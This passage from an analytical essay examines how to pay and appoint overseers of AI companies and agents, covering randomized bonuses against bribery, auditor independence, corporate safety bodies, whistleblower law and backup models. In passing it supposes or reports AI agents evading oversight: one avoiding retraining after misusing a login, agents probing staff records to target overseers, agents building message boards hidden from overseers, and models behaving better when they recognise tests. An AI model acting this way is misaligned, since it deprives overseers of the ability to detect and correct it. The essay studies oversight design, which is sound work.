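| $40,000 for everyone | $40,000 | $8,000 | Gains $12,000 |
| $100,000 for everyone | $100,000 | $20,000 | Gains nothing |
| $100,000 for 40%, chosen at random, and nothing for the rest | $40,000 | $20,000 | Gains nothing |

Under the random scheme, the plant could offer just over $20,000, which every inspector would accept, but this would use up everything it saved by dumping. If it offered a token sum instead, the 60% of inspectors without a bonus would accept, but the other 40% would report the dumping. A 40% chance of a $50,000 prosecution costs $20,000 on average, so the plant gains nothing either way. The employer pays only 40% of what the large fixed bonus would cost. If it spent the same amount on a smaller fixed bonus for every inspector, the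 plant could bribe any of them with $8,000.

The employer can cut the cost further by varying the larger bonuses. Under Ortner and Chassang's formula, the cheapest scheme still gives 60% of inspectors nothing but spreads the other bonuses between zero and $100,000. The average cost falls to about $23,400.

None of these schemes would stop every bribe. A plant that had already dumped its waste would pay up to $50,000 to avoid prosecution, and any inspector would accept $25,000. The random scheme works by making dumping unprofitable, so it would be less useful against an AI agent that had already misused a login by accident and now wanted to avoid retraining.

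Police in New York City once used a similar idea, posing as inspectors of electrical installations and arresting contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors couldn't tell the officers from real inspectors, so offering a bribe was risky even if most inspectors would have accepted it.

### When random rewards backfire

Inspectors also differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and a polluter usually can't see this. Ortner and Chassang show that adding random bonuses can then make bribery easier.

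Suppose 4% of inspectors would accept a bribe that left them $10,000 better off after allowing for the risk to their bonus, 16% would accept at $20,000, and 36% at $30,000. If all the bonuses are equal, a bribe that leaves every inspector $20,000 better off persuades 16% of them. If random bonuses mean the same bribe leaves half the inspectors $10,000 better off and half $30,000 better off, it persuades 20%. Random bonuses would instead reduce the share who accept if each further increase in the bribe persuaded fewer additional inspectors.

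Employers rarely know which case they are in. Ortner and Chassang suggest that an employer whose bonuses already vary should compare how often inspectors with different bonuses report offences. Offenders can't tell these inspectors apart, so differences in reporting reflect the bonuses. The employer can then work out which mix of bonuses would produce more reports if offenders behaved as before. A small shift towards that mix should reduce crime. Comparing total reports before and after a large change would be less reliable, because a rise could mean more crime or more honest inspectors. A company that counts staff reports about its AI agents has the same difficulty.

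### What carries over to AI

Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks should also work for people overseeing AI, because they change the overseer's incentives regardless of what she is checking. The company in the sales office example could pick a reviewer at random from outside the sales department and pay her from a central budget, so that neither the manager nor the AI agent could choose her or affect her pay. A second reviewer could reread a fifth of the logs without warning.

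The same principles apply to audits of AI developers. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed audits in other fields and concluded that auditors need to be selected and paid independently of the organization they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, and the upper two require funding from someone other than the company. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), having a public body appoint private auditors would reduce conflicts of interest but might cause delays. Public appointment also wouldn't help if the auditor sold other services to the same company.

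Random assignment is harder when an audit takes years. An auditor in Gujarat needed about three days at each plant, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that the most thorough audits of AI companies will run continuously and cost several million dollars a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. But a longer assignment also gives auditors more time to become sympathetic to the client. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that some agencies rotate their staff because regulators can unwittingly adopt an industry's way of thinking. Replacing part of an audit team each year would be a reasonable compromise.

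Repeat checks are also harder with AI. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later, but a company may have updated its model by then, so both teams would need access to the same saved version. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Plants in Gujarat could do something similar, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could turn on its filters for the day. Surprise visits solve this for a factory, but testers of an AI system would have to make the test look like ordinary use.

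Paying for accuracy works only if the auditor cares about the pay. A company that used AI systems as auditors could lower the score of one that missed faults. But Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can replace a penalised system with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record. To prevent this, the company would have to carry each system's record over to every later version.

### Secret rewards and AI systems

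Ortner and Chassang's scheme depends on secrecy, which may be hard to maintain against an AI agent inside the company. An agent that handles payroll or reads internal email could look up each inspector's bonus. An agent without that access could study past decisions to learn which inspectors report problems.

The agent wouldn't have to be certain which inspectors have bonuses. In the worked example, a token bribe stops being worthwhile only because 40% of inspectors have a bonus to protect. If the polluter could find a group in which only 20% had one, the expected cost of prosecution would fall to $10,000, and it would gain $10,000 by dumping. Ortner and Chassang suggest that employers could base bonuses on facts the polluter can't see, such as an inspector's qualifications or years of service. A company's own AI agent could probably find these in the staff records.

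Varying the chance of a repeat check may be easier to hide than varying the bonus, because it needn't appear in anyone's contract. It is also fairer to honest inspectors, who would all receive the same pay. But each inspector has to know roughly how closely her employer is watching her, and the agent might learn this from her messages.

Even perfect secrecy would not help against an unconditional benefit, because nobody has to guess what bribe will be enough. The sales manager knows what she would lose by reporting the login and what reward she would receive. On the earlier figures, reporting is worthwhile for her only if the reward is at least $15,000. If the company offered that reward to a random 40% of its managers, the other 60% would still have a financial reason to stay silent. Random rewards are therefore suited to stopping bribes, but countering an unconditional benefit requires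 a large enough reward for every overseer.

### Benefits that every auditor shares

Random assignment works when the auditors in the pool have no stake in the result, but it fails if they all have the same stake, such as shares in AI companies. Suppose an auditor holds $2 million in shares across the industry, and a report of a serious fault would lower their value by 5%. She would lose $100,000 by reporting one, whichever company she audited, and so would any other auditor with similar investments.

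Auditors can sell their shares or stay out of cases that affect them. It is harder to remove benefits that reach almost everyone, such as a pension fund that holds AI shares or a tool the auditor uses for her own work. These benefits are usually small for each person, and one critical report would hardly reduce them. They matter more when a report could lead to an industry-wide halt, because the auditor would then lose the tool, part of her pension and perhaps her future audit work.

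Central payment doesn't fully solve this either. If a levy on AI companies funds the audits, no single company can punish an honest auditor, but the fund would shrink if the industry did. Funding from general taxation would protect auditors' income even if their findings stopped the development of new models.

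## Rules for AI companies that separate overseers from the gains

The auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly after the plants stopped choosing and paying them. AI companies still choose most of the people who oversee them, including the outside auditors that six companies have promised the US government they will hire by the end of 2026. Some overseers own no shares in the company they watch, but few could stop a model on their own authority.

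| Overseer | Legal force | Who appoints them | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Part of Anthropic's charter | The existing trustees | Mostly indirect, through the board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Agreements with two state attorneys general | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Yes |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary promise | The company | None |
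| The European Commission's AI Office | EU law | The Commission | The Commission can order a withdrawal from the EU market |
| Employees who report problems | Law in California and the EU | The company | None, but they can alert someone who has it |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has five trustees. They own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time and service, according to Quartz (2026). The trust picks its own members, as Anthropic confirmed when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined. A trustee would lose no money if Anthropic withdrew a model, so B, the overseer's own loss from acting, is close to zero.

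But the trustees can't order a withdrawal or directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Their main power is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic says the directors they appointed became a majority of the board earlier in 2026.

The public offering in November made that majority less secure. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, is on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations,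 but it exempts companies that a single party controls. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

A majority on the seven-member board takes four votes, and the trust can replace only three directors by itself. If the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees didn't, the result could depend on the seventh director. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* quotes Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, as saying that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

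The trustees play little part in ordinary release decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust. So the final decision rests partly with Amodei, whose wealth depends heavily on Anthropic's share price.

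An important exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies would create much of the same risk anyway. A veto makes sense here because a company with revenue at stake would find that argument especially convenient. However, Anthropic's own staff write the report, so they can influence how much it seems to rely on the argument.

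The policy also commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model when the company has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Again, the company judges whether it has that lead. There appears to be no public case of the trust stopping or delaying a model.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, published in November 2025, describes a panel of four that can halt a release or delay it until OpenAI has reduced the risks. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He may attend meetings of the company's board but is not a member. The other three committee members sit on both boards. Altman left the committee in 2024.

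OpenAI confirmed these powers in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied before it could adopt a more conventional profit-making structure. OpenAI also promised them that safety and security would come before financial considerations. That promise is stronger than a voluntary pledge because a state official can hold the company to it.

Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Neither Beaumont nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions the committee. The committee may have acted in private, but the delay is better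 evidence that staff can stop a release than that the committee can.

Some secrecy is reasonable because committee members need to discuss unreleased products frankly. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether a committee that never intervened had no need to or was afraid to. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee delayed each year without naming the models.

The foundation also has a financial stake. It received roughly a quarter of the company in the October 2025 restructuring, so a higher valuation gives it more to spend on charity. This can influence committee members even if they don't gain personally, although a personal gain would probably influence them more.

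### Overseers with nothing to lose

Some investors and lawyers object that people with no stake can do great damage at other people's expense. Fried's example in Fortune (2026) is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company that kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. The board's decisions led several US states to sell a total of almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever holdings, and Unilever couldn't easily remove the people responsible.

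The other example is OpenAI before its restructuring. In November 2023 its nonprofit directors dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Altman returned after five days. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares.

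The directors in that dispute had full legal authority and no duty to increase profits, but they still lost. They had no stake in the share price, while the people they needed to run the company had a large one. The dispute suggests that directors without a stake are at least as likely to be too weak as too strong, though it concerned a chief executive and can't show what would happen if directors withdrew a model.

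Anthropic's lawyers planned for reckless trustees from the start. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a safeguard that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust arrangement. Shareholders could also use it against trustees whose caution was justified but expensive. Any rule that protects a company from bad trustees also gives its shareholders some power over good ones. Requiring a delay before shareholders can act would at least let the trustees make their case in public.

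### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of checks: the company's own controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

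The companies later agreed on dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

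None of this is law. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't name any auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government won't appoint a common auditor.

Each company therefore chooses its auditor and presumably pays it, much as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The company can also decide by contract what the auditor may see, which could matter as much as who pays. An auditor who read only OpenAI's written procedures would probably have missed the message boards that its agents built in 2026, but one with access to the agents' logs might have found them.

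An AI company's auditor could be more independent if a board committee hired it. US law already requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, which must appoint, pay and supervise the outside auditor of their accounts. AI companies could adopt the same rule without waiting for legislation. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee of two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. But any committee members who owned shares would still lose money if an auditor's report delayed a release.

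Anthropic's policy on outside reviewers is more detailed than the accord. An organisation that reviews Anthropic's risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company, and neither can the individuals involved or their superiors. Reviewers should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for work. Since April 2026, the trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review, according to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed, and may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

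These reviewers examine a report about a model rather than testing the model themselves. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic doesn't yet promise to wait for their comments before deciding.

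The European Commission has much stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help and request access to the model. The Commission can then order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The officials earn public salaries, so they wouldn't lose fees by finding a fault. These enforcement powers have applied only since August 2026, and an order wouldn't stop the company from using the model internally in another country.

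Strict independence rules may also exclude the best judges of a new model, who often work for an AI company, used to work for one or hope to. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations do the kind of review it wants. An auditor chosen at random from a small pool could miss problems that an expert with a conflict of interest would have found.

Company experts can explain the system and help design tests, while someone without a stake decides what to report. METR worked roughly this way on OpenAI's premises when it studied the Hugging Face attack. Outside auditors may still be too slow in an emergency, so a company also needs staff who can suspend a model at once. The auditor can review the suspension afterwards.

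### Legal protection for staff who report

Employees usually see a problem before any auditor does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some of them since January 2026. Developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not punish a covered employee for reporting concerns if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

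The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The cause must also be on a short list, which includes help with biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in many separate users would probably not qualify. The Act's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most product engineers. Other California laws still protect ordinary employees who report illegal conduct.

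SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, whose contact with three OpenAI researchers was at issue in their dismissal.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Protection Directive covers more people, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. Idowu and colleagues note that it requires safe reporting channels as well as protection from retaliation. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. But it covers only reports about breaches of EU law, and a dangerous decision may be legal. The AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a fault in a model a company uses only for its own experiments.

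SB 53 wouldn't help the sales manager, because her company uses an AI agent but doesn't develop one, and misusing a finance login is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. In Europe she might be protected if the agent had broken data protection law, but neither law would replace her lost bonus.

Protection removes only the part of B that comes from retaliation. To increase s, the reward for reporting, a government has to pay. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence that giving informants a share of the fines, as US financial regulators do, can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share might do little under SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million and an employee would therefore receive at most $300,000 per violation. Many AI researchers could lose more than that in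 unvested shares. A worthwhile reward would need larger fines or a separate public fund.

Companies worry that rewards and legal protection will encourage mistaken reports and expose their secrets. Investigators could indeed waste weeks on a misunderstanding, but both laws require reasonable grounds for a report. A confidential report to a regulator also exposes fewer secrets than a frustrated employee talking to a newspaper.

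Some companies promise more than the law requires. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, which must include a director if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can compare them with what they know. However, Anthropic writes the scaling policy itself and can change it. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, proposed federal protection that would include contractors.

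### Bonuses that a company can take back

UK banking rules address a different part of the problem: banks often pay a bonus before anyone discovers what it rewarded. Larger banks must defer at least 40% of the bonus of anyone whose decisions can seriously affect the bank's risks, and pay out the deferred part over at least four years. They must also be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. If Barings had followed the minimum rules, it would still have been holding back about £90,000 of Mary Walz's £300,000 bonus for 1993 when it collapsed.

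Making the sales manager's bonus reclaimable raises F, the penalty she faces if her employer discovers the concealment. On the earlier figures, she would lose $50,000 in pay if auditors found out, and losing her $20,000 bonus as well raises F to $70,000. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only $7,000, so she still gains by staying silent. But if the longer period gives auditors a three-in-ten chance, the expected penalty rises to $21,000, which is more than her bonus, so she no longer gains. Most of the increase comes from the extra time auditors have to discover the problem.

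Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act imposes such rules on AI developers, so deferred pay is at most a suggestion for them. It would suit faults that come to light within a few years, but is of little use against a catastrophe that leaves no company to reclaim the money.

Bankers dislike waiting for their bonuses, so a bank that defers them may have to offer more to attract staff. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to four in 2025, partly out of concern for competitiveness. An AI developer could limit the cost by applying a deferral rule only to people who can approve a release or overrule an objection to it.

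A second UK rule, which fits safety staff better, requires banks to pay people in risk and compliance according to how well they do that job, independently of the results of the business they oversee. An AI developer that copied this rule would give its safety testers no targets for revenue or daily users. At OpenAI, a goal such as the 5% increase in daily users would not affect the pay of anyone who judged whether a new version was safe.

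Shares are harder to deal with than revenue targets, because safety testers who own shares can lose money by recommending a delay even if they have no target. Copying bank pay rules exactly could make this worse, because senior bankers must receive at least half of their bonus in shares or similar instruments. An AI company would do better to pay these testers in cash and have them sell the shares they already own.

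Giving up shares in a fast-growing company could cost an employee millions, so the best testers might go to a rival. The developer could offer higher salaries and apply the restriction only to the few people who make the final safety judgement. Other safety researchers could keep their shares and advise those people. This would still be expensive, but if a company can't find anyone willing to judge its models without owning its shares, it has good reason to let an outsider judge them.

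### A substitute ready to use

Changing how overseers are paid and appointed reduces what they personally lose by stopping a model. Having a substitute for the model also reduces what everyone else loses, including customers who might otherwise campaign against the decision.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires financial firms to plan how to leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. They must identify alternatives and test the plan. The duty can apply to a bank that relies on a commercial AI model, but it doesn't require the model's developer to keep a replacement available.

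A developer might still find it worthwhile to keep an older model ready as a substitute. In the earlier example of a 30-day withdrawal, an older model that replaced most of the sales reduced the cost from $3 billion to $0.6 billion, a saving of $2.4 billion. If keeping that model ready costs $100 million a year, the developer saves money on average when the chance of a withdrawal is above about 4% a year. Society also benefits, because the developer becomes willing to withdraw the new model when the risk of disaster is 2%, instead of waiting until it reaches 10%.

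A company that thinks a withdrawal is less likely than that would see the substitute as a waste. Spare computing capacity is expensive, and the company could use it to train the next model. This is a reason for a legal duty, because the company doesn't count most of the harm that a faster withdrawal would prevent.

The substitute may also have the same fault, because an older model from the same developer probably learned from similar data and rewards. Going back one version didn't remove GPT-4o's sycophancy. A model from another company is less likely to share a particular fault but is harder to connect to the customer's other software, as the Department of Defense found when it replaced Claude. For the most critical work, the safest substitute is people who can still do the job without AI, although they need regular practice.

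A developer could also practise withdrawing an AI system by moving a small share of its customers to the substitute for one day each month and measuring how much work they lose. Managers could then estimate the losses from a withdrawal, which they might otherwise greatly overestimate. They would also learn which customers can't switch, while there is still time to help them.
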